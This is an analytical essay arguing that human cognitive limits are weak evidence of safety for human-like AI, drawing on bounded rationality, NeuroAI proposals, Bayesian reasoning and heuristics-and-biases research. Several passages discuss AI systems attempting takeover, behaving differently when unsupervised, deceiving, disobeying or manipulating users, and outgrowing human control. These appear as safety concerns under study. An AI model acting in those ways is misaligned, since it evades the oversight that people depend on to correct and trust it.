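# Why bounded human cognition is not evidence of safety: biases, heuristics and powerful humans

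## What bounded rationality is, and why it was proposed as a model for safe AI

Bounded rationality is decision-making by an agent with limited information, time, memory and computation. All human decisions are made this way. Nobody who looks for a flat, picks a chess move or votes in an election has examined every option and its consequences. The idea took shape in the 1950s as a correction to economic theories that treated people as perfect calculators, and it later spread to psychology, philosophy and computer science. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, hope that an AI with similar limits might be safer and easier to predict than one without them. They reason that humans are the only general intelligence anyone has long experience of, and that these bounded agents mostly manage to live together. The hope can mean that limits guarantee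 safety, that they are some evidence of it, or only that a few particular human mechanisms are worth copying, and these claims need very different amounts of support.

### The maximiser and the house seller

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, described the "economic man" of traditional theory. This person knows nearly everything relevant about the situation, has stable preferences, and can calculate which available action leads to the best result. If $V(s)$ is the value of an outcome $s$, and $P_a(s)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to it, economic man works out the sum $\sum_s P_a(s)V(s)$ for every possible action and takes the action with the largest total. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or could do it, when the situation is at all complex. In chess, for example, an exact solution would require a player to evaluate more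 positions than there are molecules in the universe, a comparison by Simon that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

Simon's everyday example of the alternative, from 1955, is a person selling a house. The seller settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, treats any offer above it as satisfactory and any offer below it as unsatisfactory, and accepts the first satisfactory offer. Offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller can't compare them all and pick the highest. This is Simon's main reply to the economist's objection that a rational seller would want $25,000 rather than $16,000.

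Simon later named this strategy satisficing, which means searching only until an option meets a threshold for "good enough", called the aspiration level. The value function takes only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory, and the chooser looks for an action whose possible outcomes all score 1. There may be no such action, or several. This approach can greatly reduce the search. Simon tried a procedure of this type on two middle-game chess positions, where looking sixteen moves ahead gives about $10^{24}$ legal continuations, and needed to examine fewer than a hundred.

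How well satisficing works depends on the situation. Simon at first treated it as second best, writing of people who satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than sixty years of research and finds that satisficing usually does worse than optimising under risk, where the chooser knows the probabilities, but can do very well under uncertainty, where the chooser does not know them. Engineers also satisfice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine-learning classifier that maximises accuracy while merely meeting set thresholds for running time and false alarms.

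This would appeal to somebody worried about AI. A standard fear is that an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible would pursue that goal at the expense of human health and safety. Such a system applies heavy optimisation pressure, meaning that it searches very hard for the options that score highest on its objective, whereas a satisficer stops early. But the $15,000 is a threshold on the seller's own scale, which doesn't measure what happens to the buyer.

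### Short cuts, errors and the cost of thinking

A heuristic is a short-cut rule for making a judgement or choice using only part of the available information, such as "take the first offer over $15,000" or "buy the brand you recognise". Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) note in *Heuristic decision making* that, on the classical view, heuristics should produce more errors than full calculation because they ignore information. They treat this as a claim to test case by case, since the assumptions behind full calculation often fail in the real world.

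A bias is an error that goes in the same direction across cases, unlike random error. A bathroom scale is biased if it always reads two kilos heavy, but not if its readings vary randomly by two kilos in either direction. Similarly, people who have just watched television pictures of a plane crash tend to overestimate the danger of flying. Heuristics and biases are easily confused because heuristics can cause biases, but a heuristic is a method, while a bias is a pattern in the results. A good heuristic in the right setting may produce little bias.

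There is a further complication, which is that thinking costs something. The statistician Leonard Savage put it with a bet on a remote digit of π. By the rules of ideal rationality a person offered this bet ought to compute the digit, since it follows logically from things the person already knows. A sensible person would do no such thing if the computation cost more than the prize. Resource rationality builds on this point. It is the view that a mind makes the best use of limited computation, once one counts the cost of thinking. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a given brain and situation as the one that maximises

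$$E[u(\text{result})] - E[\text{cost}]$$

where the first term is the expected usefulness of the judgement that the heuristic delivers, and the second is the expected cost of the time and mental effort it uses up. The maximum runs only over heuristics that the brain in question can actually execute. Nobody has to solve this equation in their head. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, development and learning have mostly solved it already, so that people come to a decision with a decent rule in hand. On this view some famous errors, anchoring on an arbitrary number among them, may be the price of a good bargain.

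Lieder and Griffiths write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they offer the framework as a tool for building models of the mind rather than as a new standard for judging it. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, a paper from May 2026, reports that recent AI safety proposals have adopted resource rationality because AI systems must serve humans whose cognitive abilities are limited and whose preferences may be inconsistent. This is a reason for an AI to understand bounded people, but it does not by itself justify making the AI bounded.

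The last two terms distinguish limits by where they come from. Internal limits are those of the mind itself, such as memory, attention, speed and computation. External limits come from the world around an agent, and include rivals of similar strength, law, institutions and dependence on others. Simon already distinguished "internal" from "external" constraints, and remarked that part of what a theorist calls the environment may lie within the skin of the organism. In the house example, the seller's internal limit is that they cannot remember every comparable sale in the district. Their external limit is that they cannot safely lie about the rotten roof beams, because the buyer has a surveyor and a lawyer. Both affect the sale, but only the external limit has much to do with whether the buyer gets cheated.

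### Two ideas from neuroscience

In this literature, attention means selection under scarce capacity. More reaches the senses than the brain can process, so the brain handles some of it thoroughly and drops the rest. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, report that people hold about seven items in working memory, give or take two, need up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image, and take longer to choose as the uncertainty among the alternatives grows. Lieder and Griffiths give the everyday example of consumers who fail to cut their spending as their bank balance falls, though they can check the balance for free. According to Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the attention mechanisms in transformers, the network design behind today's language models, also work by selecting the relevant inputs. But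 they add that a transformer runs dense calculations over billions of parameters at every step, whatever the input, so its selection involves much less scarcity than human attention does.

The other idea is uncertainty minimisation. On this account the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver next, and what travels inward from the eye is mostly the error, the difference between prediction and signal. The error can be reduced by changing the belief or by changing the world. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs, gave Filan the example of someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds but is not holding one now. That person can drop the expectation or pick up the cup. Kulveit regards the predicting part as fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists. The claim that the same machinery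 also drives action, called active inference, has strong supporters and many doubters. A system that only reduced prediction error would make its surroundings more predictable, with no particular pull towards food or company. The theory therefore adds "fixed priors", expectations that evolution has set and experience cannot revise. For example, the brain always expects a normal body temperature, so a cold person finds a sweater. What the agent pursues depends on which expectations are fixed, so the same machinery would presumably work equally well with different ones.

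### From a theory of people to a plan for AI

The most direct plan is to build human limits into the machine on purpose, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Their design would cap storage at 10 gigabytes, because much more would let the machine store all of English Wikipedia, and would limit working memory to two or three items. It would also include selected human biases. The planning fallacy, people's habit of misjudging what a plan will take, should make the machine mishandle any takeover attempt. The spotlight effect, the exaggerated sense that others are watching, should make it behave the same with and without supervision. They acknowledge that a machine this constrained may not achieve general intelligence at all, and that the design doesn't show how to build a safe AI that is smarter than people.

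Neuroscientists have since made a broader and more careful proposal. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) calls humans "an attractive model for AI safety". (NeuroAI is AI research that draws on neuroscience.) It gives four reasons: people cope with conditions far from anything in their experience, explore the world without constantly getting hurt, grasp what a speaker means beyond the literal words, and cooperate. The paper traces these properties to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. It argues that evolution has put strong constraints on human behaviour so that people can learn from a society and take part in it. Engineers who understood those constraints might be able to transfer them to AI.

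Two items on that list, coping with novelty and understanding a speaker, are abilities, and being short of memory or computation does not help a person do either. So although this proposal is often discussed alongside bounded minds, it relies mostly on things that brains do well.

Mineault and colleagues sort the possible benefits under three headings: robustness, specification and assurance. The headings come from a framework published in 2018 by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in a post that Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, credits to Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini. Robustness means responding safely to unexpected inputs, or at least failing gracefully. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, Mineault gives the example of an image-recognition model that correctly labels a photograph of the family dog as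 a chihuahua. When carefully chosen noise, too faint for a person to see, is added to the photograph, the model confidently labels it a microwave. A person still sees a dog, and if researchers knew why, they might be able to fix a security vulnerability.

Specification is the problem of getting a system to do what people mean rather than what they literally say. The paper-clip maker fails here because it follows its instruction literally, whereas a human employee would have understood that nobody wanted clips that badly. Assurance is the ability to check that a system works as intended. Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to understand complex biological networks from the outside, and some of their methods also work on artificial ones. The projects range from training AI on recordings of brain activity to simulating whole brains in biological detail, and many are only rough plans.

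More recently, *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) presents closer exchange between brain science and AI as a path to systems that are safe, interpretable and human-like. In a report on a workshop held by the US National Science Foundation in August 2025, Zador and colleagues point to the layered way the body controls movement. Reflexes in the spinal cord pull a hand away from something painful within milliseconds, leaving the slower cortex free to plan. They would like robots to have the same arrangement, with flexible upper layers that learn and simple lower layers that have formal safety guarantees. This is a good example of a specific brain mechanism that engineers might copy for a specific reason. They add that machines that keep learning after release will be hard to certify, and that machines that model emotions could manipulate their users.

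### Safe, predictable, steerable

A human-like AI is attractive partly because it would be familiar. Mineault and colleagues write of an intelligence "which we have experience dealing with". Familiarity ought to make a system more predictable, meaning that an observer can say in advance what it will do, whether or not it is harmful. It might also make a system more steerable, meaning that the people responsible for it can change what it is trying to do and it will go along with the change. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes one way this could work. It divides the brain into a part that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired part that sets the learner's goals and rewards. An engineer who understood the second part would know where to intervene to change a system's goals.

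An agent is safe if it does not cause serious harm across the situations it may meet, including those in which it could do so unpunished. An agent can be predictable or steerable without being safe. A guard dog that always attacks anyone who climbs the fence, even when its owner shouts at it to stop, is highly predictable, but it is neither safe nor steerable. Retraining it to obey every command would make it steerable, but the safety of a child who climbs over after a ball would then depend on the owner.

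Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, takes human and animal intelligence as a guide but does not expect predictability from it. He proposes a modest standard, "bounded alignment", by analogy with bounded rationality. An agent meets it if its behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. That is roughly what people expect from well-behaved humans and trained animals, and Minai thinks nobody should expect more. A generally intelligent agent needs autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning to be useful, but these also enable it to deceive and disobey. Its designers also cannot anticipate every situation it will meet or what it will do there. If Minai is right, copying the human pattern more faithfully would also copy some human unpredictability.

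Mineault and colleagues discuss their own doubts in a box titled "Are Humans Safe?". Humans wage war, show systematic biases, favour their own family and group, and often fail to cooperate across social boundaries. Their shortcuts in judgement leave them open to manipulation. A naive copy of the brain would reproduce these flaws along with the strengths. Choosing an exemplary person to copy, such as Gandhi, raises philosophical problems, and even a faithful copy might turn out differently after different experiences, as identical twins do. Mineault and colleagues therefore propose copying only selected properties, chiefly the robustness of human perception and the capacity for cooperation and for understanding other minds. They warn that some attempts to replicate neural systems could increase the risk.

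They claim only that particular human mechanisms are worth copying, which is much weaker than claiming that bounded minds are safe. Whether the good parts can be cleanly separated from the bad ones is a further question. A more immediate practical obstacle is that many of the aspects of cognition that matter most for safety are poorly understood, as Mineault concedes in the essay for The Transmitter. Neuroscientists do not yet know why doctored images fail to fool people, how the brain balances competing rewards, or how people simulate one another's minds well enough to cooperate.

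## The argument from human limits to safety, premise by premise

An engineer who wants to copy one part of the brain, such as whatever lets people recognise a dog in a doctored photograph, does not need a theory of why people behave well. Anyone who claims that an AI with human limits would be safe does need one. Written out in full, that argument has five premises:

1. Humans are boundedly rational.
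2. Humans are safe enough to live with.
3. Humans are safe because they are bounded.
4. Engineers could give an AI the same bounds.
5. The AI would keep those bounds as it became more capable and went into use.

The conclusion is that such an AI would also be safe enough to live with.

The conclusion follows only if "because" in premise 3 means that the limits are enough to make an AI safe, either by themselves or together with whatever else the AI has. If human limits protect other people only in combination with human sympathies, a human upbringing and a police force, then an AI that has the limits and nothing else may not be safe.

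It also matters how tight the bounds are. Every physical machine has finite memory and computation, even a paper-clip maker with a warehouse full of processors. If being bounded were enough, every AI would already be safe and nobody would need to add limits. So the argument has to be about roughly human limits. Trazzi and Yampolskiy explicitly want a machine whose abilities do not exceed a person's by several orders of magnitude.

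### Who accepts which premises

Few people hold all five premises outright. Trazzi and Yampolskiy come closest, since they would add human limits deliberately, but even they do not think limits on hardware are sufficient. A machine with human speed and memory might still think better than people do, rebuild its own hardware, or buy computing power online. They have to assume that further limits in the software would prevent all this, so the premise that the AI would keep its bounds is one they hope to make true through engineering.

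*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two proposals related to the argument. Eth (2017) considered simulating a whole human brain, preferably that of a particularly moral person, the most likely path to safe AGI. The other proposal is to build AGI with a brain-inspired design, because people already know a lot about human drives and could use that knowledge to anticipate dangers. Eth's proposal relies on the person being good, and the brain-inspired design relies on familiarity, so neither relies on human limits. The review objects to Eth's proposal because a simulated brain would have very different surroundings and abilities from the original, and might be less moral as a result. A brain-inspired design might be even worse, because it could lack safeguards that an exact copy would keep.

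Likeness to humans may matter less than it seems. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticises a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts catastrophe from AIs with alien motives. A very strange AI could still follow instructions safely, and a human could be a terrible choice for dictator.

Almost nobody disputes that humans are bounded. The premises that an AI could share human bounds and that it would keep them are about machines and markets. The remaining two premises are about people, and there is a long record of how people have behaved.

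### Are people safe?

If "safe enough to live with" means only that most people are safe to sit next to on a train, the premise is true. A stricter sense of safety also covers situations in which an agent could do serious harm and go unpunished. Plato's story of the ring of Gyges, reprinted in the textbook chapter *Why Be Moral?*, describes such a situation. A shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon, who tells the story, suggests that a just man with the ring would behave no better than an unjust one. This thought experiment proves nothing about real people, but it does illustrate a gap in everyday observation, since nearly everyone we meet could be caught.

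*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, an essay on giving AI something like human social instincts, works through the same worry as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that the writer, when tempted to lie, imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. If honesty depends on imagining this, it depends on some chance of discovery, and a vastly more intelligent agent could think of lies that nobody would ever discover. The optimist replies that, on closer introspection, the writer dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, yet is quite happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public. This looks more like pride in being honest than fear of the consequences. The essay concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup, and not automatically.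 This evidence is one person's introspection, but psychologists have also studied the question directly by giving people power over others in experiments.

Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, a short page of comments from AI safety forums, takes a less charitable view. It matches known failures of AI systems with human ones. A system that exploits its reward signal is like a drug addict, and a cleaning robot trained in a factory but put to work in an office is like people living in a modern world they did not evolve for. One comment describes humans as badly designed AIs whose safety has passed tests only "for a very narrow distribution of inputs". According to another, human friendliness is largely a tool for cooperating with people of similar power, and often breaks down when someone gains a lot of power.

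*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) points out that people have had thousands of years to learn how human intelligence goes wrong, and they still have not figured out how to get along with each other. None of this refutes the everyday version of the premise, that ordinary people in ordinary circumstances behave tolerably well. It is reasonable to grant this and ask why they do.

### Other explanations of good conduct

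Social instincts are an obvious possible explanation for why people behave safely. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* attributes much of ordinary decency to two innate rewards. People feel good when a friend is happy ("Sympathy Reward") and when someone they like or admire thinks well of them ("Approval Reward"). Approval Reward also develops into pride, so someone who admires honest people comes to enjoy being honest, even in private. Neither reward has much to do with limited memory or computation.

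Comparison with other species supports this. Econlib's *The Cooperative Ape* quotes Raihani, who studies the evolution of cooperation, listing concern for the welfare of others and the ability to take another's perspective among the traits that set humans apart from other species. Other species also have limited memory and attention, often more limited than a person's, so these limits cannot have produced those traits in humans.

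People also mostly live among others of similar strength, so a bully can expect retaliation. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, write that social norms and institutional structures also make it "tolerably safe" to delegate tasks to human beings, but do not yet constrain AI systems. *Alignment is social* treats getting self-interested people to act for the good of others as the basic alignment problem of every human society. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) describes how civilisations learned over millennia to address this problem by setting boundaries and rules and continually correcting them.

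Finally, people die. Even a very successful tyrant has only a few decades, and the heirs may want something else. This limit is separate from the limits on human thinking, so an AI with a seven-item working memory would not also have a short life.

All these explanations fit better than boundedness does with the fact that people's conduct varies enormously while their cognitive limits stay much the same. Someone who loots a shop during a blackout has the same working memory as the day before, when the alarm was on, so a change in those limits didn't cause the looting. The limits could still be a necessary part of the background.

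A defender of the argument can reply that limits are the reason people are of similar strength. Nobody can remember everything, plan fifty moves ahead or hold a thousand conversations at once, so nobody can outwit the whole town. This reply has some merit. But if it is right, limits protect people only while everybody has roughly the same ones. If one resident of a village thought a thousand times faster than the rest, it would be little comfort to the neighbours that this resident also had limits. The useful advice would then be to keep an AI no stronger than those around it. Copying the human brain is only one way to attempt that, and not an obviously reliable one.

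### The missing comparison group

To find out whether a tablet prevents headaches, a researcher compares people who take it with similar people who don't. The same comparison is impossible for bounded rationality, because all humans are bounded. Data about human conduct, however extensive, therefore can't isolate the effect of boundedness on how people behave.

Comparisons between people with tighter and looser limits are hard to extend to computers because the human range is tiny. In working memory, for instance, most people are within a few items of one another. The gap between people and computers is far larger. Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote an estimate that neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second, which makes them some ten million times slower than a 2-gigahertz processor. Any trend found across the human range would have to hold far beyond anything measured to apply to computers.

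Comparing humans with other animals doesn't supply the missing evidence either. A crocodile has much tighter cognitive limits than a person and is much more dangerous to be near, so tight limits alone do not make an animal safe. But a crocodile also lacks human sympathies and a human upbringing, so the comparison can't show how much limits contribute to safety in a creature that has both. To learn that, we would need to compare humans with a group of minds that had human drives, upbringing and laws but far looser limits, and no such group exists.

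### How much the evidence is worth

The usual way to measure the strength of a piece of evidence is to ask how much more probable it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. This number is the likelihood ratio. Let $B$ be the hypothesis that human-sized bounds make minds safe, and let $G$ be the observation that most people behave decently most of the time. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(G\mid B)}{P(G\mid \text{not }B)}$$

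A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence, because it was equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more the observation favours the hypothesis.

The numbers in the following example are purely illustrative. Suppose someone starts out giving $B$ a probability of 0.2. If bounds do make minds safe, this person expects to see decent conduct with probability 0.9. If they don't, the person still expects it with probability 0.8, because sympathy, neighbours of similar strength, courts and short lives would produce mostly decent conduct anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and Bayes' rule gives

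$$P(B\mid G)=\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.8}=\frac{0.18}{0.82}\approx 0.22$$

(In the denominator, the first 0.8 is the starting probability that $B$ is false, and the second is the chance of decent conduct if $B$ is false.) So all the evidence of ordinary human decency raises this person's probability for $B$ from 0.20 to 0.22.

The result depends most on how likely people would be to behave decently if cognitive limits did not make minds safe. Somebody who put that probability at only 0.1 would get a likelihood ratio of 9, and would end up with a probability of about 0.69 that limits do make minds safe. The rival explanations are important because each one that holds up pushes the first probability towards 0.9 and the likelihood ratio towards 1.

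There are billions of decent people, but they can't each be counted as independent evidence. Decent neighbours share the same instincts and the same police force, so once the first few have turned out to be decent, the next one is about equally likely to be decent whether or not $B$ is true. If each neighbour did multiply the odds by another 1.125, twenty of them would be enough to raise the probability from 0.20 to about 0.73. But nearly all of the evidence comes from the general pattern, and further examples add very little.

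The claim that bounds do not guarantee safety is different from the claim that human conduct is very weak evidence that bounds make minds safe. A single bounded person who does serious harm disproves the guarantee, and there have been many. But evidence can be good without guaranteeing its conclusion, as dark clouds are good evidence of rain. A list of dictators and poisoners therefore disproves the guarantee without showing how strong the evidence is. The evidence is weak because the likelihood ratio is small, but it still slightly favors the hypothesis, since 0.22 is a little more than 0.20.

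Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that bounded minds are safe. Anyone able to ask about their species' chances of survival belongs to a species that has survived, whether those chances were excellent or terrible. This problem applies to extinction but not to smaller disasters such as murders and wars, which leave survivors who can count them. Humanity also had no means of destroying itself for nearly all of its history, and it has had nuclear weapons for only about eighty years.

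### Bounded alignment

The best defence of trusting human-like minds is Minai's standard of bounded alignment, which does not depend on the limits of human cognition. Minai asks only that general intelligence behave as people expect well-behaved humans and trained animals to behave, in ways that are almost always acceptable to almost everyone. In his example, even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need the abilities that make disobedience possible, or it would constantly have to ask for instructions. On this view, demanding perfect alignment means demanding something no human has achieved.

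*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering delegation. Whenever one party delegates a task to another, the instructions are incomplete, and values differ between communities. Some misalignment is therefore to be expected, and because perfect alignment is impossible even in principle, the remaining problem is one of governance.

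In Minai's "bounded alignment", "bounded" describes the alignment, not the mind. He expects AGI to have vast computational resources and to out-think people. He attributes people's good behaviour to drives and upbringing. Children learn values in stages that match their abilities, and owners house-train a puppy before it can do anything complicated. He would like AI to learn its values the same way from the beginning, rather than have engineers add them to a finished system. So Minai treats well-behaved people as safe enough to live with, but he does not attribute their good behaviour to limits on their thinking.

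His standard works well for people. Parents don't demand a proof of safety from a babysitter. It is less clear that the standard suits an agent that exists in many copies, thinks fast and has a lot of power.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a care worker makes 100 decisions a day that matter, and that one in 10,000 of them is unacceptable. That is one bad decision every hundred days, a rate most families would gladly accept. A million such workers make 10,000 bad decisions a day between them, and societies cope with numbers like that. A million copies of an AI whose decisions are also acceptable 99.99% of the time, but which works ten times as fast, would make 100,000 bad decisions a day. The copies would also tend to make the same mistake in the same circumstances, possibly within a few hours of each other, whereas human carers go wrong in different ways and can often catch each other's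 errors.

Power raises a separate problem, because Minai's definition measures how often the agent's conduct is acceptable but not how bad the exceptions are. This rarely matters with a well-behaved human, because one ordinary person can do only limited damage. It matters more with trained animals, the other half of his comparison. Many families let a labrador sleep in the children's room, but hardly any would let a tiger with an equally good record sleep there.

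Minai concedes much of this. AGI agents could copy their minds easily and might live far longer than people, and their initial good behaviour could wear away over such a life. Even values that an agent learned early and deeply could fail under stress, as they do in humans. If the agents become much more intelligent than people, he writes, people may be no more able to constrain their attitudes than chimpanzees can constrain human ones, and the choice is to live with the risk or hope that true AGI never arrives. Minai's claim is about the best that anyone can get, which may not be good enough, so a reader could agree with him throughout and conclude that nobody should build such agents.

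*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) shares Minai's doubt about general guarantees, and adds that a society of individually aligned AI models would not necessarily be safe. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) is more encouraging about limited delegation. It proves, for idealised agents, that a person can rationally delegate every kind of decision to an agent with different values only if that agent is almost perfectly aligned. Delegating one particular type of problem can be rational even when the agent is moderately misaligned, if its greater knowledge or abilities make up for the difference in values. By that reasoning, a boundedly aligned AI might be a sensible choice for reading X-rays or running a warehouse, but a government that let it decide everything would need it to be much better aligned than well-behaved humans are.

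## Heuristics and biases: errors that follow a pattern

Part of the appeal of a human-like AI is that human mistakes are familiar. Psychologists have studied them for half a century, and many are in the same direction in most people who make them. If an AI made the same mistakes, its users might at least be able to predict them. How well they could do so depends on how the mistakes arise.

Faraway objects look blurred, so people treat blur as a sign of distance, and on most days this works. In fog, nearby objects look blurred too, and people overestimate how far away they are. These errors don't average out, because the fog pushes every guess in the same direction. In very clear air, people underestimate distance instead. The example comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people use similar shortcuts to judge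 probabilities and quantities.

People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people listened to lists of well-known men and women, and wrongly judged that the sex with the more famous names was also the more numerous. Common things are usually easier to recall, and the abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty* calls such rules "highly economical and usually effective". They fail when something other than distance makes an object look blurred, or when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes an example easy to recall.

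### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to whatever number a person started from. In a classic experiment that Tversky and Kahneman report in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, participants watched the experimenter spin a wheel of fortune. They judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% in the group that saw it stop at 65. Offering money for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

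The starting number can also come from a person's own unfinished arithmetic. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 among those who saw 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8 and 2,250 among those who saw the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers, ran out of time, and adjusted upwards by far too little.

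Anchoring has replicated very well, unlike many findings in psychology. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) retested thirteen effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American. Anchoring appeared in every sample on all four questions used to test it, which included the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago. Its size ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 in Cohen's d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. With a d of 1, the average member of the higher group is above about 84% of the lower group. The original study found a d of 0.93, but it used a different design and averaged over fifteen questions, so the larger figures don't mean that anchoring has grown stronger. Two newer effects tested in the same project did not replicate, including a shift towards conservatism after seeing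 an American flag.

Some anchoring may occur because participants reasonably take a number the experimenter mentions as a hint. That can't fully explain the wheel of fortune result, because participants watched the wheel produce the number, so they had no good reason to treat it as one.

### Framing

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently depending on how the same choice is described. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people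 would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

| Description | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

Saving 200 out of 600 people means letting 400 die, so a person with settled preferences should give the same answer to both versions. Tversky and Kahneman found similar reversals among university teachers and physicians. To explain the pattern, they propose that people count gains and losses from a reference point, which the wording moves, and that they mostly avoid risk when they see gains and accept it when they see losses.

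The framing effect replicated in the replication project, but it was about half as large as in the original 1981 study (d = 0.60, compared with 1.13). It was statistically significant in 86% of the samples, and it was about as strong outside the United States as inside, and online as in the laboratory.

### Overconfidence

Researchers test whether people know how much they know by asking for a range instead of a single answer. A participant might give one value that they think the Dow Jones average has only a 1% chance of being below, and another that they think it has only a 1% chance of being above. If people judged their own knowledge correctly, the true value would fall outside these ranges 2% of the time. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman surveyed in 1974, it fell outside about 30% of the time.

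*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that the word "overconfidence" covers. People may overestimate their own performance, as when a student thinks she got five answers right but got three. They may wrongly think they did better than others. Or they may be too sure that a belief is accurate, an error that Moore and Healy call overprecision and that the experiment with ranges measures.

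Moore and Healy show that the first two errors often go in opposite directions. On hard tasks people overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but think they did better. This can happen without vanity. A student might expect to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz, find it surprisingly easy, and score 9. She isn't sure how well she did, so she sensibly guesses a score between 5 and 9, say 8. She knows even less about her classmates, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, say 7. If they also scored 9, she has underestimated herself and wrongly concluded that she beat them. Overprecision is more persistent. Some ways of asking the question reduce it, but Moore and Healy found no method that makes people systematically too unsure.

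Overconfidence was not among the thirteen effects in the replication project, but it has been tested on a very large scale outside the laboratory. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected predictions about the American economy since 1968. *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (The Irish Times, 2024) describes an analysis of 16,559 of these forecasts, in which the forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were right only about two-thirds of the time. The forecasters were trained and received regular feedback. *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024), a summary of the research, reports that the forecasts showed little optimistic bias, so people can be badly overconfident without favouring any particular conclusion.

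Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared the uncertainty these forecasters stated with the size of their errors. The two matched on average for forecasts of up to a year but not for longer ones, so describing economic forecasters as overconfident in general would be too simple.

### The case for simple rules

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks this line of research judges people by the wrong standard. In his view, called ecological rationality, a rule of thumb is good or bad only relative to an environment. A rule that looks silly in a laboratory test may work very well in the setting where people normally use it. *Rationality as Relevance Realization* (Riedl, 2022) traces the dispute to a disagreement about uncertainty. Researchers who follow Tversky and Kahneman compare people with the laws of probability, which assumes that uncertainty can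 be expressed as numbers. Gigerenzer's side argues that this assumption isn't useful for most of life, where nobody can list all the outcomes, let alone give each one a probability.

The most surprising part of Gigerenzer's position is that a rule which ignores information can be more accurate than one which uses everything, even if thinking costs nothing. This follows from a result in statistics called the bias-variance trade-off. Suppose a method estimates some quantity from a sample of data, and imagine repeating this with many different samples. Its average squared error is

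$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

A method's bias is how far its average estimate is from the truth. Its variance is how much its estimates differ from sample to sample. A method that fits every detail of the data tends to have little bias, but it also fits accidents of the particular sample, which increases its variance. A crude method's estimates err in one direction but vary little between samples.

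For example, somebody might want to estimate a new restaurant's average delivery time. Individual deliveries vary around that average with a standard deviation of 12 minutes. The simple rule is to ignore the restaurant's record and guess the average for all restaurants in town, which is 6 minutes off. This guess never changes, so its squared error is always $6^2=36$. The alternative is to average the restaurant's deliveries so far. This estimate is unbiased, so its expected squared error equals its variance, which is $144/n$ after $n$ deliveries. With only two deliveries that is 72, so the simple rule is better despite its bias. After four deliveries the methods tie at 36, and after sixteen, averaging the restaurant's deliveries is much better, with an expected squared error of 9.

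Companies try to predict which past customers will buy again. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier's review of heuristics describes a test of a rule that experienced managers use for this, which is to treat a customer as lost after a fixed number of months without a purchase, such as nine. The rule uses only the time since the last purchase. It was compared with a statistical model that estimates each customer's buying and dropout rates. For a clothing retailer, the managers' rule classified 83% of customers correctly and the model 75%. For an airline the scores were 77% and 74%, and for an online CD shop both scored 77%.

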